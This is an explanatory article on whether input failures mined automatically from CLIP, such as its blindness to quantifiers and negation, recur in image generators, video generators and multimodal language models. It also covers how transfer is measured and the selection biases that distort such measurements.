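# Do automatically mined failures transfer across models and system types?

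## What does it mean for a mined failure to transfer?

Failure mining uses automated tools to find inputs that an AI model handles wrongly and sort them into categories described in plain words, such as "ignores negation". A mined failure transfers if another model or system also handles it wrongly. The source model is the one on which the tool found the failure, and the target model is the one on which an evaluator then tests it. Transfer matters because developers build the same few components into many products, and testing a component once takes less work than testing every product that contains it.

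*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) presents MultiMon, a tool that searches for sentences with different meanings that CLIP, a widely reused OpenAI model linking text and images, turns into nearly the same vector. The paper illustrates this with the captions "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". If an image generator relies on CLIP to process its prompts, will it draw the same table for both captions? Will a video generator do so, or a later model that may not use CLIP at all?

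### What CLIP computes

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. An encoder is a network that turns its input into vectors for the rest of a system to use, and such a vector is an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million images with their captions, collected from the internet. The measure of closeness throughout is cosine similarity,

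cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It reaches its maximum of 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths.

Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 image–caption pairs. Within a batch of N pairs, the procedure compares every image with every caption, which gives N true pairings and N² − N false ones, and adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairings and lower that of the rest. Write s_ij for the similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by a learned scale factor. The loss for image i is then

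−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ),

which is small only when the image's own caption scores well above the others in the batch. A matching term runs over images for each caption, and the total loss averages the two.

This loss doesn't compare captions with each other, so the two cups captions move apart only if their accompanying images require it. A batch drawn from 400 million pairs will seldom contain two captions that differ only in a quantifier. An encoder can probably do well by registering "table" and "cups" but hardly registering how many cups there are. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that captions with explicit quantities are scarce and that this style of training lets an encoder overlook attributes such as number, but it reports no experiment testing that explanation.

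When Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 write new pairs differing in a quantifier, the average cosine similarity under CLIP was 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. They point out that a downstream system could in principle exploit the remaining difference.

### From the encoder to a picture or an answer

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the basis of the open-source generator Stable Diffusion, does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The network that removes the noise, the denoiser, learns by minimising

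E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²,

where ε is the noise actually added, ε_θ the denoiser's estimate of it, z_t the noisy compressed image at step t, and τ(y) the encoded prompt. To condition a generator on text is to supply that last term.

The encoded prompt enters the denoiser through a cross-attention layer, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The queries Q come from the emerging image, while the keys K and values V come from the text vectors. Each region of the image takes in a weighted average of the text vectors, with most weight on those that match it best. The denoiser has no other access to the words, so if the encoder erases the difference between "a few" and "many", no later step can restore it. A well-trained denoiser might still detect a difference that the encoder only shrank.

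CLIP's similarity score uses a single summary vector for each caption, which the encoder computes at an end-of-text marker. *Reason out Your Layout* (2023) explains that Stable Diffusion instead receives one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). According to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), versions 1.4 to 2.1 have no separate whole-caption input, while the later SDXL has one alongside the token vectors. A high similarity score therefore means that two captions have similar summary vectors, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't use in that form. CLIP's text encoder also processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for "a table with" are identical in the two captions and any difference begins at the quantifier. The vectors at the quantifier may well be further apart than the two summary vectors.

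Evidence is mixed on how much the image model does with the text encoder's output. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) suggests that the image model itself does much of the combining of words into a scene. But in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), a version of the generator Imagen trained with a counting-aware CLIP did about twice as well on counts as one trained with ordinary CLIP. So the encoder affects whether the generator gets quantities right, but doesn't fully determine it.

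Video generators have a similar layout. *T2VAttack* (2025) lists their main parts as a text encoder, a diffusion network and a video decoder, and the encoder may be CLIP, the text-only model T5, or a multimodal language model.

A multimodal language model receives images and answers in text, so it uses the other half of CLIP, the image encoder. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, a much-copied example. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) traces how LLaVA processes an image. The system crops and resizes the image, divides it into 576 patches, and passes them to CLIP's image encoder, which returns a vector for each. A small adapter network maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then takes them together with the question's tokens and writes its answer. LLaVA's developers kept the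 encoder's weights frozen, so LLaVA contains the same encoder a miner would have examined.

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5 solves many spatial problems on which CLIP, with the same image encoder, does no better than chance. They note that CLIP compares one summary vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 takes in all 576 patch vectors.

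Laid end to end, the paths are:

- Mining on text: caption → CLIP text encoder → one summary vector → comparison with another caption's vector.
- Image generation: caption → CLIP text encoder → one vector per token → denoiser → decoder → picture.
- Answering questions about an image: image → CLIP image encoder → one vector per patch → adapter → language model, together with the question → answer.

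### How a tool mines failures

Mining tools usually search for wrong behaviour, group the cases, describe each group in words, and generate new cases from the description. The search is difficult because software needs some sign that an output is wrong. Tools that look for weaknesses in image classifiers can check answers against human labels. MultiMon has no labels, so it relies on what Tong and colleagues call erroneous agreement.

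If no single output could be right for both x and y, a model that gives the same output for both must be wrong on at least one. The tool can flag the pair without identifying which one is wrong or what the right output would have been. This argument holds strictly only for identical outputs and incompatible inputs, and the cups pair meets neither condition perfectly. Its embeddings are merely close, and a table with seven cups might pass for "a few" or "many". The second problem is probably minor, since *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reports that people use such words fairly consistently.

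MultiMon also uses a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, to check independently that two sentences differ in meaning, and discards pairs that this encoder also places close together. It gives the 150 remaining pairs that are most similar under CLIP to a language model, which proposes general descriptions, such as that CLIP fails to distinguish "few", "some" and "many". The language model then writes new pairs to fit each description. An individual failure is one input, or pair of inputs, that is handled wrongly. A failure category is the described pattern, which Tong and colleagues call a systematic failure.

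The same method works on images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searches for image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and calls them CLIP-blind pairs. People inspected the pairs and wrote questions about the visible differences, and GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns. *Unveiling Glitches* (2024) likewise lists 14 faults of CLIP's image encoder, including confusion between action and stillness.

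MultiMon doesn't generate images while it searches, so the search takes little compute, but the failures it finds are failures of an encoder. Someone has to look at a generator's images to find out whether it gets the same prompts wrong.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes adversarial attacks as small, carefully crafted changes to an input, often imperceptible, that alter a network's output. Erroneous agreement is close to the reverse, because the model treats two inputs the same even though anybody can tell them apart. It also doesn't require an attacker to construct a perturbation, since anyone who wants a picture of a table might type the cups caption. And someone uninvolved in the mining can write new failing inputs by hand from a description like "ignores quantifiers", but not from a pattern of pixel changes.

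### Downstream, sideways and forward

*Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks the transfer of adversarial attacks from easy to hard: between networks of the same architecture trained on different data, between architectures built for the same task, and between networks built for different tasks. Transfer from CLIP to Stable Diffusion would be the hardest case in this ranking, because CLIP matches captions to images and Stable Diffusion generates images. But it may be the easiest case for failures in CLIP's encoder, because Stable Diffusion works from that encoder's output.

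In downstream transfer, the target system contains the source model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 contains CLIP's text encoder, and LLaVA contains its image encoder. Newer image generators often don't use CLIP, or use it as only one of several encoders. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) describes the move from CLIP in Stable Diffusion to T5 in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, and then to a full language model in Qwen-Image. *i1* (2026) notes that many recent systems combine several encoders. In a system that combines CLIP with T5, T5 might supply the difference between "a few" and "many" that CLIP blurs. Downstream transfer can also be tested with source models other than CLIP. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as a frozen encoder, so an evaluator could mine failures from Qwen2.5-VL and test whether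 they transfer to Qwen-Image.

Sideways transfer is when a failure recurs in a model that has a different architecture and doesn't contain the source model. The two models share no component that could explain the recurrence, so it needs another explanation, such as similar training data. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar 25 quantity words were to "fewer" and "more" in nine CLIP models, and the scores rose and fell at much the same words in all nine. "Zero" came out closest to both "fewer" and "more". They conclude that the error is systematic and not specific to one model. This is weaker evidence of sideways transfer than it looks, because the nine models differ mainly in their image encoders. Radford and colleagues trained them all on the same data and used one text-encoder design, changing only its width.

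In forward transfer, a failure found in one model also appears in a larger or newer one. Kajić and colleagues tested 12 image generators on prompts with "many", "a few", "no" and similar expressions, and had people judge the results. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 20.6%, version 2.1 scored 27.9%, SDXL scored 31.2% and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 33.9%, where random choice would give 24.6%. The difficulty with quantifiers eased but persisted through three successors. According to Podell and colleagues, however, version 2 also replaced the original CLIP text encoder with one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, and SDXL uses one of each. Comparing versions within a product line can therefore mix forward transfer with sideways transfer.

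### Same input, same category, same wrong output

The direction doesn't specify how much of a failure must recur to count as transfer. In the narrowest sense, a failure transfers if the same input also fails on the target, for example if the target draws at least one wrong table when given the two cups captions. Even this can be ambiguous, because generators start from random noise and may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Kajić and colleagues generated five images per prompt for each model.

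A stricter definition of transfer requires the second system to produce the same wrong output. Zhang and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion mostly draws seven pandas when asked for five. A second generator that draws four fails on the same input but makes a different error. This test applies only to systems that produce the same type of output. If CLIP gives similar embeddings to prompts for a crowded table and a nearly bare one, we might predict that an image generator will draw the two tables alike, but not whether both will be crowded or both nearly bare.

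The category of failure can also recur without the specific errors recurring. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) tested three multimodal language models on choosing a quantifier for a scene. All did poorly, but FROMAGe favoured "many", BLIP-2 often chose "none" or "all", and LLaVA favoured "some", largely regardless of the picture. "Misuses quantifiers" describes all three, but knowing one model's habitual answer would not have helped predict another's.

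A category can even transfer when none of the mined inputs do. Imagine two generators with these results:

| Pair of captions | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| a few / many cups on a table | fails | correct |
| a few / many books on a shelf | fails | correct |
| a few / many apples in a bowl | correct | fails |
| a few / many chairs in a room | correct | fails |

The source and the target each fail on half of these quantifier pairs, but on different objects. An evaluator who reruns only the mined failures, cups and books, will find that the target passes both and may wrongly conclude that nothing transferred. The example is invented but plausible. Nine of the 12 generators that Kajić and colleagues tested drew exact numbers of objects more accurately when the objects had common names than when they had rare ones, so accuracy with quantities depends partly on the object being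 counted. Models trained on different images could easily fail on different objects.

A failure can also seem to transfer when the target fails for a different reason. Most of the generators in that study sometimes left out the requested object, and a target that draws no cups fails on "a table with a few cups" for reasons unrelated to quantifiers. Also testing the target on "a table with cups" would reveal this.

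Claims that a category of failure transfers also need care, because a vague enough description will fit almost any model. One of MultiMon's 14 categories is "subtle differences", and every generator probably misses some of those. An evaluator would learn far more from finding that a new model treats "a few" as "many", because that prediction is much more likely to be wrong.

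## How is transfer measured, and how much would appear by chance?

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on the same 1,000 inputs. Model A, the source, fails on 200 of them. Model B, the target, fails on 150, including 90 that A also fails on. Whether 90 is large depends on what it is compared with, and the usual measures of transfer use different comparisons.

### Transfer rate, base rate and lift

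The transfer rate is the share of A's failures that also fail on B: 90/200, or 45%. On its own this means little, because a target that failed on everything would score 100%. The base rate is the share of comparable inputs, not selected for failure, on which B fails, here 150/1,000 or 15%. Dividing the first by the second gives the lift:

lift = P(B fails | A fails) / P(B fails) = 0.45 / 0.15 = 3.

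An input that A gets wrong is three times as likely as an ordinary input to fail on B, a lift of 3. A lift of 1 would mean that inputs A gets wrong are no more likely than ordinary ones to fail on B.

The transfer rate depends on direction. From B to A it is 90/150, or 60%. Lift is the same both ways, but its maximum depends on how often the models fail. A target that fails on half of ordinary inputs can't have a lift above 2, while one that fails on 1% could in principle reach 100. A lift of 1.8 on a weak image generator may therefore be a stronger result than a lift of 5 on a good one, and readers can't tell this from a paper that reports only the lift.

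The ratio also depends on which inputs are used as the baseline. B fails on 60 of the 800 inputs that A passed (7.5%), so using those 800 as the baseline would give a ratio of 6 from the same data.

### Jaccard overlap and error consistency

Jaccard overlap divides the number of inputs that both models fail on by the number that at least one fails on. If one model fails on 200 of 1,000 inputs, another fails on 150, and they share 90 failures, the overlap is 90/260, or about 0.35. If the errors were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 30 shared failures and an overlap of 30/320, or about 0.09.

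The overlap expected by chance depends heavily on the error rates. If two models each fail independently on half of all inputs, their expected overlap is 0.33, almost the same as the overlap between A and B. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) reports overlaps of 0.32 to 0.37 between current models. Readers need the error rates to tell whether figures like these exceed chance.

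Counting how often two models agree, right or wrong, has the opposite problem, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the arithmetic: two models that are each 95% accurate and err independently still agree on 90.5% of inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. Applied to right and wrong answers, they call it error consistency:

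κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B).

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect from independent models with accuracies p_A and p_B. Of the 1,000 inputs, A and B both fail on 90 and both pass 740, so c_obs is 0.83. With accuracies of 80% and 85%, c_exp is 0.71, so κ is 0.12/0.29, or about 0.41. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same inputs.

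*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa by modeling one classifier as copying the other's result on some share of inputs and responding independently on the rest. When the two accuracies are equal, kappa equals the copied share. For A and B, whose accuracies differ slightly, the paper's formula gives a copied share of 37.5%.

Klein and colleagues also show that unequal accuracies cap kappa. The cap of 0.83 for A and B matters little, but other caps matter a great deal. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people averaged about 78% correct and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 18%. Kappa can't rise much above 0.12 at those accuracies, which partly explains the 0.068 that Geirhos and colleagues found and read as a sign of very different strategies. Klein and colleagues still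 conclude that the broad gap between people and machines holds up, but that many of the reported differences between individual models do not.

The highest kappa Geirhos and colleagues found between networks was 0.79, for two classifiers of different designs tested on line drawings. All their networks had been trained on ImageNet, so we can't tell from this result whether the similarity came from the data or something else. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies, so a high kappa doesn't establish that two systems work alike internally.

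None of these measures shows whether B makes the same mistake as A. For multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Random choice among three wrong options would produce a match one third of the time, and two related Llama models matched 97% of the time. One third is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for chance with a version of kappa that also uses the probability each model gives to each option. It too treats wrong options as equally likely, which the paper describes as a very strong assumption. Image generators don't choose from a list of options, so anyone testing them has to define "the same mistake" by hand.

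### Accuracy across categories

If the claim is that a failure category transfers, an evaluator can compute each model's accuracy in each category and correlate the two lists. Suppose the 1,000 inputs divide as follows:

| Category | Inputs | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 200 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Size | 200 | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| Position | 200 | 30 | 25 | 12 |
| Negation | 200 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
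| Quantity | 200 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The correlation is 0.99. It would still be 0.99 if the last column were all zeros, because the calculation uses only each model's totals. A high correlation therefore supports the claim that B will also be weak on quantity, but it doesn't show whether B will fail on the same inputs as A. It is also based on five points here, and would be based on only 14 for MultiMon's categories.

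The categories in the table also explain part of the lift. If errors were independent within each category, we would expect about 40 shared failures instead of 30, so the lift within categories is 90/40, or about 2.2.

Pooling data from different sources can hide a correlation or create a misleading one. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), a predictor of which topics a language model would get wrong correlated with accuracy consistently, and often strongly, within each language. The correlation nearly disappeared when all the languages were pooled, because some languages were harder than others overall. Pooling an easy test set with a hard one could also make two models' failures correlate only because both models do worse on the hard set.

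### Difficulty alone produces lift

A lift of 3 looks like good evidence that A and B share something, but it needn't be. Take two models with no common parts, and give them 200 hard inputs, which each fails with probability 0.6, and 800 easy ones, which each fails with probability 0.05. Apart from that, their errors are independent. On average:

- Each model fails on 200 × 0.6 + 800 × 0.05 = 160 inputs, a base rate of 16%.
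- Both fail on 200 × 0.6² + 800 × 0.05² = 74 inputs.
- The transfer rate is 74/160, or about 46%, and the lift is about 2.9.

Jaccard overlap is 0.30 and kappa is 0.36, nearly the same as the values for A and B, even though neither model in this pair copied anything from the other.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for NASA. Engineers had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would rarely fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that such teams might write that fail on input x. For two programs drawn at random, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance. In terms of lift,

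lift = 1 + Var(θ) / (mean θ)².

In the example, the variance is 0.0484 and the squared mean is 0.0256, so the lift is again 2.9. Eckhardt and Lee show that failures are independent only if θ is constant, that is, if every input is equally hard. Real inputs are never equally hard, so some lift above 1 is normal.

Programs can fail on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran programs from 48 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Some of that excess may come from agents that used the same model.

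Lift can also fall below 1. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulty function, so the variance becomes a covariance. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies the idea to image classifiers and notes that the covariance can be negative, which means that inputs that are hard for one kind of model tend to be easy for the other.

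An evaluator who wants a list of prompts likely to fail on a new product can use a lift of 2.9 whatever its cause, but the lift doesn't show that a shared encoder is to blame, because prompt difficulty could produce the same number. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, an input's difficulty is its failure rate across some population of programs, so it depends on which programs are included. If every model in the population learned from captions that seldom mention quantities, prompts about quantity will count as hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the weakness the evaluator is trying to study.

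### What selection does to mined inputs

So far both models have been tested on the same unselected inputs. Mining keeps only the inputs on which the source model failed, and some of those failures are due to chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare the problem to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times. A few will land heads all ten times and look rigged until they are flipped again.

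The effect can be large in practice. Models scored 11.7 percentage points lower on ImageNet-v2, a rebuilt version of a standard image-classification test, than on the original. Its builders had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who accepted the label, using about ten annotators per image. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image and found that the sets were not well matched, with 80.7% acceptance for the new images and 85.2% for the old. After they corrected for this, 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

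This kind of noise lowers a miner's transfer rate. If a generator gets each of 1,000 prompts wrong on 10% of attempts, one pass will yield about 100 failures, but the generator will fail again on only about ten of those in a second pass. A target that also fails on ten would show a transfer rate of 10%, which looks like a lack of transfer even though the generator repeats its own failures at the same rate.

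Testing a successor model on its predecessor's failures can mislead in a similar way, because some failures will disappear on a second try even if the model hasn't changed. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, a 2026 paper on a small language model trained in successive rounds, the first round seemed to help on an exam that the experimenters had selected using the original model's answers. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, the gain was 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Later rounds brought real gains, raising the share of correct answers from 8.3% to 16.7%.

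Selection can instead inflate apparent transfer when people choose prompts for their effect on a reader. Researchers include a prompt in a paper's figure because the target drew something visibly wrong, so every prompt in the figure fails and the apparent transfer rate is 100%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, openly makes this kind of choice. It admits a prompt only if a failure on it would look absurd, a criterion called "Shock Value", and if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts each. The second condition is easy to meet, since a prompt that each model gets wrong 3% of the time has a 46% chance of producing at least one error in 20 attempts. The five best models tested later answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Most of the tested models were newer than those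 used for selection, so both model improvement and chance errors during selection could have contributed to these scores.

### Test sets filtered against one model

A mined set is also biased against the model whose failures it contains. Overall, A is 80% accurate and B is 85% accurate. On A's 200 failures, A scores zero and B scores 55%, while on B's 150 failures, B scores zero and A scores 40%. Neither comparison shows which model is better.

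Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how far this unfairness extends. They removed the easy examples from four language-understanding datasets with the AFLite algorithm. AFLite trains 64 simple classifiers on an adversary model's internal representations of the examples, discards every example that at least three quarters of the classifiers get right, and repeats this on the rest. They did this with 18 different adversaries and tested 18 separately trained models on each filtered set.

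Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder test sets for all models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. A tested model that came from the same pretrained model as the adversary usually dropped several places and never rose.

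That last finding is a kind of transfer as well as a bias. The tested model and the adversary were trained separately from a common starting point, but examples selected against the adversary were still harder for the tested model than for unrelated models. The experiment covers only text models of a type now several years old. Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in datasets of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model, but had too few adversaries to be confident.

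They suggested two possible reasons for the unstable rankings: filtering might favour some models over others, or it might push all of them so close to guessing that their order becomes random. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) provides evidence for both. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of a popular multiple-choice exam, and its builders dropped questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Among 75 models, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order on the original questions that remained, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets. Among models scoring at least 30% on those questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets. But descendants of Llama-2, the model line that supplied four of the panel's eight models, did worse than the added difficulty would explain.

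Li also proves that a panel member's vote can never raise its own score on the surviving questions, as long as it is scored on the same answers that were used for voting. The vote matters only when the other members' votes leave the outcome undecided, and then the question is kept if the member fails it and removed if the member passes. With random panels of eight, being on the panel lowered a model's score by about 4 points on a coding benchmark and 6.5 on the exam. The penalty shrank to 0.4 points with 96 models on the coding benchmark and to 1 point with 64 on the exam. On the coding benchmark, members still lost 1.2 points when scored on answers that weren't used for voting, which came from the same tasks in another prompt format. Since the penalty shrinks as panels grow, mining several sources together should reduce the bias against each of them, though Li found that a panel dominated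 by one model line still slightly disadvantaged that line's other models.

Filtering also collects bad questions. Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed with the official MNLI label on 88.5% of the full set but only about 73% of the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. If an input's official answer is wrong, every competent model will be marked wrong on it, so the failure will appear to transfer. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for language models, and repaired faulty items. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the question or the official answer had been wrong. For image generators, the equivalent is a prompt so ambiguous that a judge could fault almost any picture.

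### Designing a transfer test

Testing on new inputs avoids much of this problem. An evaluator can settle on a category's description first, write new inputs from it, and run all of them on both source and target, including those the source passes. If writing new inputs is impractical, the evaluator can choose categories using one half of the existing inputs and measure transfer on the other half. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses a similar split for leaderboards, ranking models on one half of the tasks and scoring the selected models on the other, over 200 random splits.

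The test also needs a control set that nobody selected for failure, and Tong and colleagues included a control condition for MultiMon. Ideally the controls resemble the mined inputs in length, subject and number of objects. In the difficulty example, three quarters of the source's failures are hard inputs. The target would fail on 46% of a control set with the same mix, and the lift would drop from 2.9 to 1. For pairs like "a few cups" and "many cups", suitable controls might change the colour of the cups instead of the quantity. Comparing the results with both ordinary and matched controls would show how much of the lift comes from difficulty.

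Repeated samples separate stable failures from unlucky ones. Hou and colleagues count a question as an error only if a model gets it wrong all three times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) averaged repeated numerical estimates from 15 models and found that their average errors on each question correlated strongly, at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Rerunning the source on its own mined failures is just as useful. If it repeats only half of them, a 45% transfer rate to the target is close to the most one could expect. If it repeats them all, the same rate means that more than half of its failures didn't transfer.

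The precision of a transfer rate depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of samples. If 90 of 200 failures recur, the 95% confidence interval for the transfer rate runs from about 38% to 52%. If 9 of 20 recur, it runs from 26% to 66%. Klein and colleagues found that intervals for kappa were about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs. Ten versions of the cups prompt also carry less information than ten unrelated prompts, so the interval calculation should treat variants as a group, as Kelly and colleagues do.

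Finally, a judge has to decide whether each output is wrong. A judge who knows that a prompt came from the mined list expects a bad picture, and "a few cups" is vague enough that they can call most pictures wrong. When Engstrom and colleagues remeasured ImageNet, they mixed old, new and control images in the same grids so that annotators couldn't tell which dataset an image came from. Judges in a transfer test could likewise see mined and control outputs in random order, without the name of the model that produced them.

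## Do failures mined from CLIP's text encoder recur in image, video and 3D generators?

Failures mined from CLIP's text encoder often recur in image generators. The main evidence comes from Tong and colleagues, who developed MultiMon and used it to mine the encoder. They ran 100 of the resulting caption pairs and 100 control pairs through image generators, and counted failures in 80% of the mined pairs and 20.5% of the controls. They also published wrong outputs from a video generator and a 3D generator, but no failure rate for either.

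### From captions to categories

MultiMon searched two collections of sentences: 616,767 photo captions from MS-COCO and 157,351 sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing logical inference. It compared every pair within each collection and treated two sentences as different in meaning if their similarity under the second encoder, DistilRoBERTa, was below 0.7. Tong and colleagues counted 33,922 erroneous agreements in SNLI and more than 2.1 million in MS-COCO, but only the 150 pairs most similar under CLIP fit in the language model's prompt.

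The 0.7 limit was deliberately set low to keep out paraphrases, even though this would exclude many pairs with different meanings. It also excludes pairs that DistilRoBERTa confuses just as CLIP does, so the search favours errors peculiar to CLIP. That should make the scraped pairs somewhat less likely to cause failures in systems with other encoders.

GPT-4 proposed 14 categories from the scraped pairs, Claude v1.3 proposed 11 and GPT-3.5 proposed 8. Some categories came from only one collection, with differences in tense coming from MS-COCO and differences in number from SNLI. The list therefore reflects what a language model identified in a few hundred extreme cases, and a third collection might well add to it. The scraped pairs did contribute, though, since GPT-4 proposed only two of the 14 categories when Tong and colleagues asked for them without showing it any pairs.

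GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs for each category, in two batches of 41. One pair is "a man teaching a woman" and "a woman teaching a man", and another is "a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds". The generators later received pairs like these, written from the descriptions, rather than the scraped captions.

### What the success rates count

Tong and colleagues count a new pair as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. A 100% success rate therefore means that CLIP encodes every pair in the category similarly, not that every resulting image is wrong.

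They also asked GPT-4 to write pairs about self-driving cars and about the game Pokémon Go, using the same 14 descriptions. The success rates were:

| Category | No set subject | Self-driving | Pokémon Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 98.7% | 100% | 77.1% |
| Temporal differences | 96.2% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Who does what to whom | 91.5% | 97.1% | 79.5% |
| Absence or presence | 91.5% | 51.2% | 87.8% |
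| Spatial relations | 89.6% | 93.8% | 71.1% |
| Subtle differences | 86.6% | 82.9% | 53.9% |
| Numerical differences | 72.0% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Near synonyms | 65.9% | 17.0% | 46.3% |
| Intensity | 62.5% | 94.6% | 38.5% |
| Subject identity (age, gender) | 62.2% | 71.1% | 51.2% |
| Actions and states | 41.5% | 94.7% | 61.0% |
| Attribute differences | 35.3% | 51.2% | 92.0% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 27.0% | 19.5% |

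According to the paper's introduction, 12 categories have a success rate of at least 50%, but by the rates in the first column only 11 do. Homonyms hardly qualify as a CLIP failure. GPT-4 proposed them as a pattern in the scraped pairs, but almost none of the new pairs it wrote to fit that pattern reached the threshold.

Only negation and temporal differences stay above 95% for all three kinds of subject. Attribute differences range from 35.3% to 92.0%, and actions and states from 41.5% to 94.7%, so knowing that CLIP "ignores attributes" isn't enough to predict how often it will do so for a particular kind of object. The descriptions do carry over to subjects that the miner never searched. Pokémon Go came out after both sentence collections, and the average success rate there was still 66.9%.

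The rates also depend on which model writes the pairs, even when CLIP stays the same. Given GPT-4's description of the quantifier failure, GPT-4 wrote pairs that succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% for Claude and 0% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's pairs had an average similarity of only 0.74, so they probably differed in more than the quantifier.

### Mined pairs on four image generators

For the downstream test, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned each of 100 caption pairs from MultiMon to one of four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) or Midjourney 5.1. The generator produced one image for each caption. Two of the authors then compared each image with both captions and chose the first caption, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if they matched either image to the wrong caption or to neither.

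The process for making the control pairs was the same, except that it started from random MS-COCO captions instead of captions with similar CLIP embeddings. A language model still proposed categories and wrote new pairs to fit them. This is a sensible control because generators might fail on anything a language model writes. The annotators didn't know which pairs were controls.

By the measures used for other transfer tests, the transfer rate is about 80%, the base rate is 20.5%, and the lift is 3.9 out of a possible 4.9. With 100 pairs in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are about 71% to 87% for the mined pairs and 14% to 29% for the controls, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

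Tong and colleagues pooled the two annotators' labels, which would give 200 verdicts on 100 pairs and probably explains the half percentage point in 20.5%. They don't report how often the annotators agreed. Blinding may also have helped less than usual, since someone who helped build MultiMon could easily guess where "a lion hunting a gazelle" and "a gazelle hunting a lion" came from.

#### How they chose 0.88

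Tong and colleagues used the same test to set the threshold behind the success rates. They grouped the pairs by CLIP similarity and plotted the share of failures in each group. The share rose fairly steadily and jumped at 0.88, where about 65% of pairs failed, and they set the threshold there.

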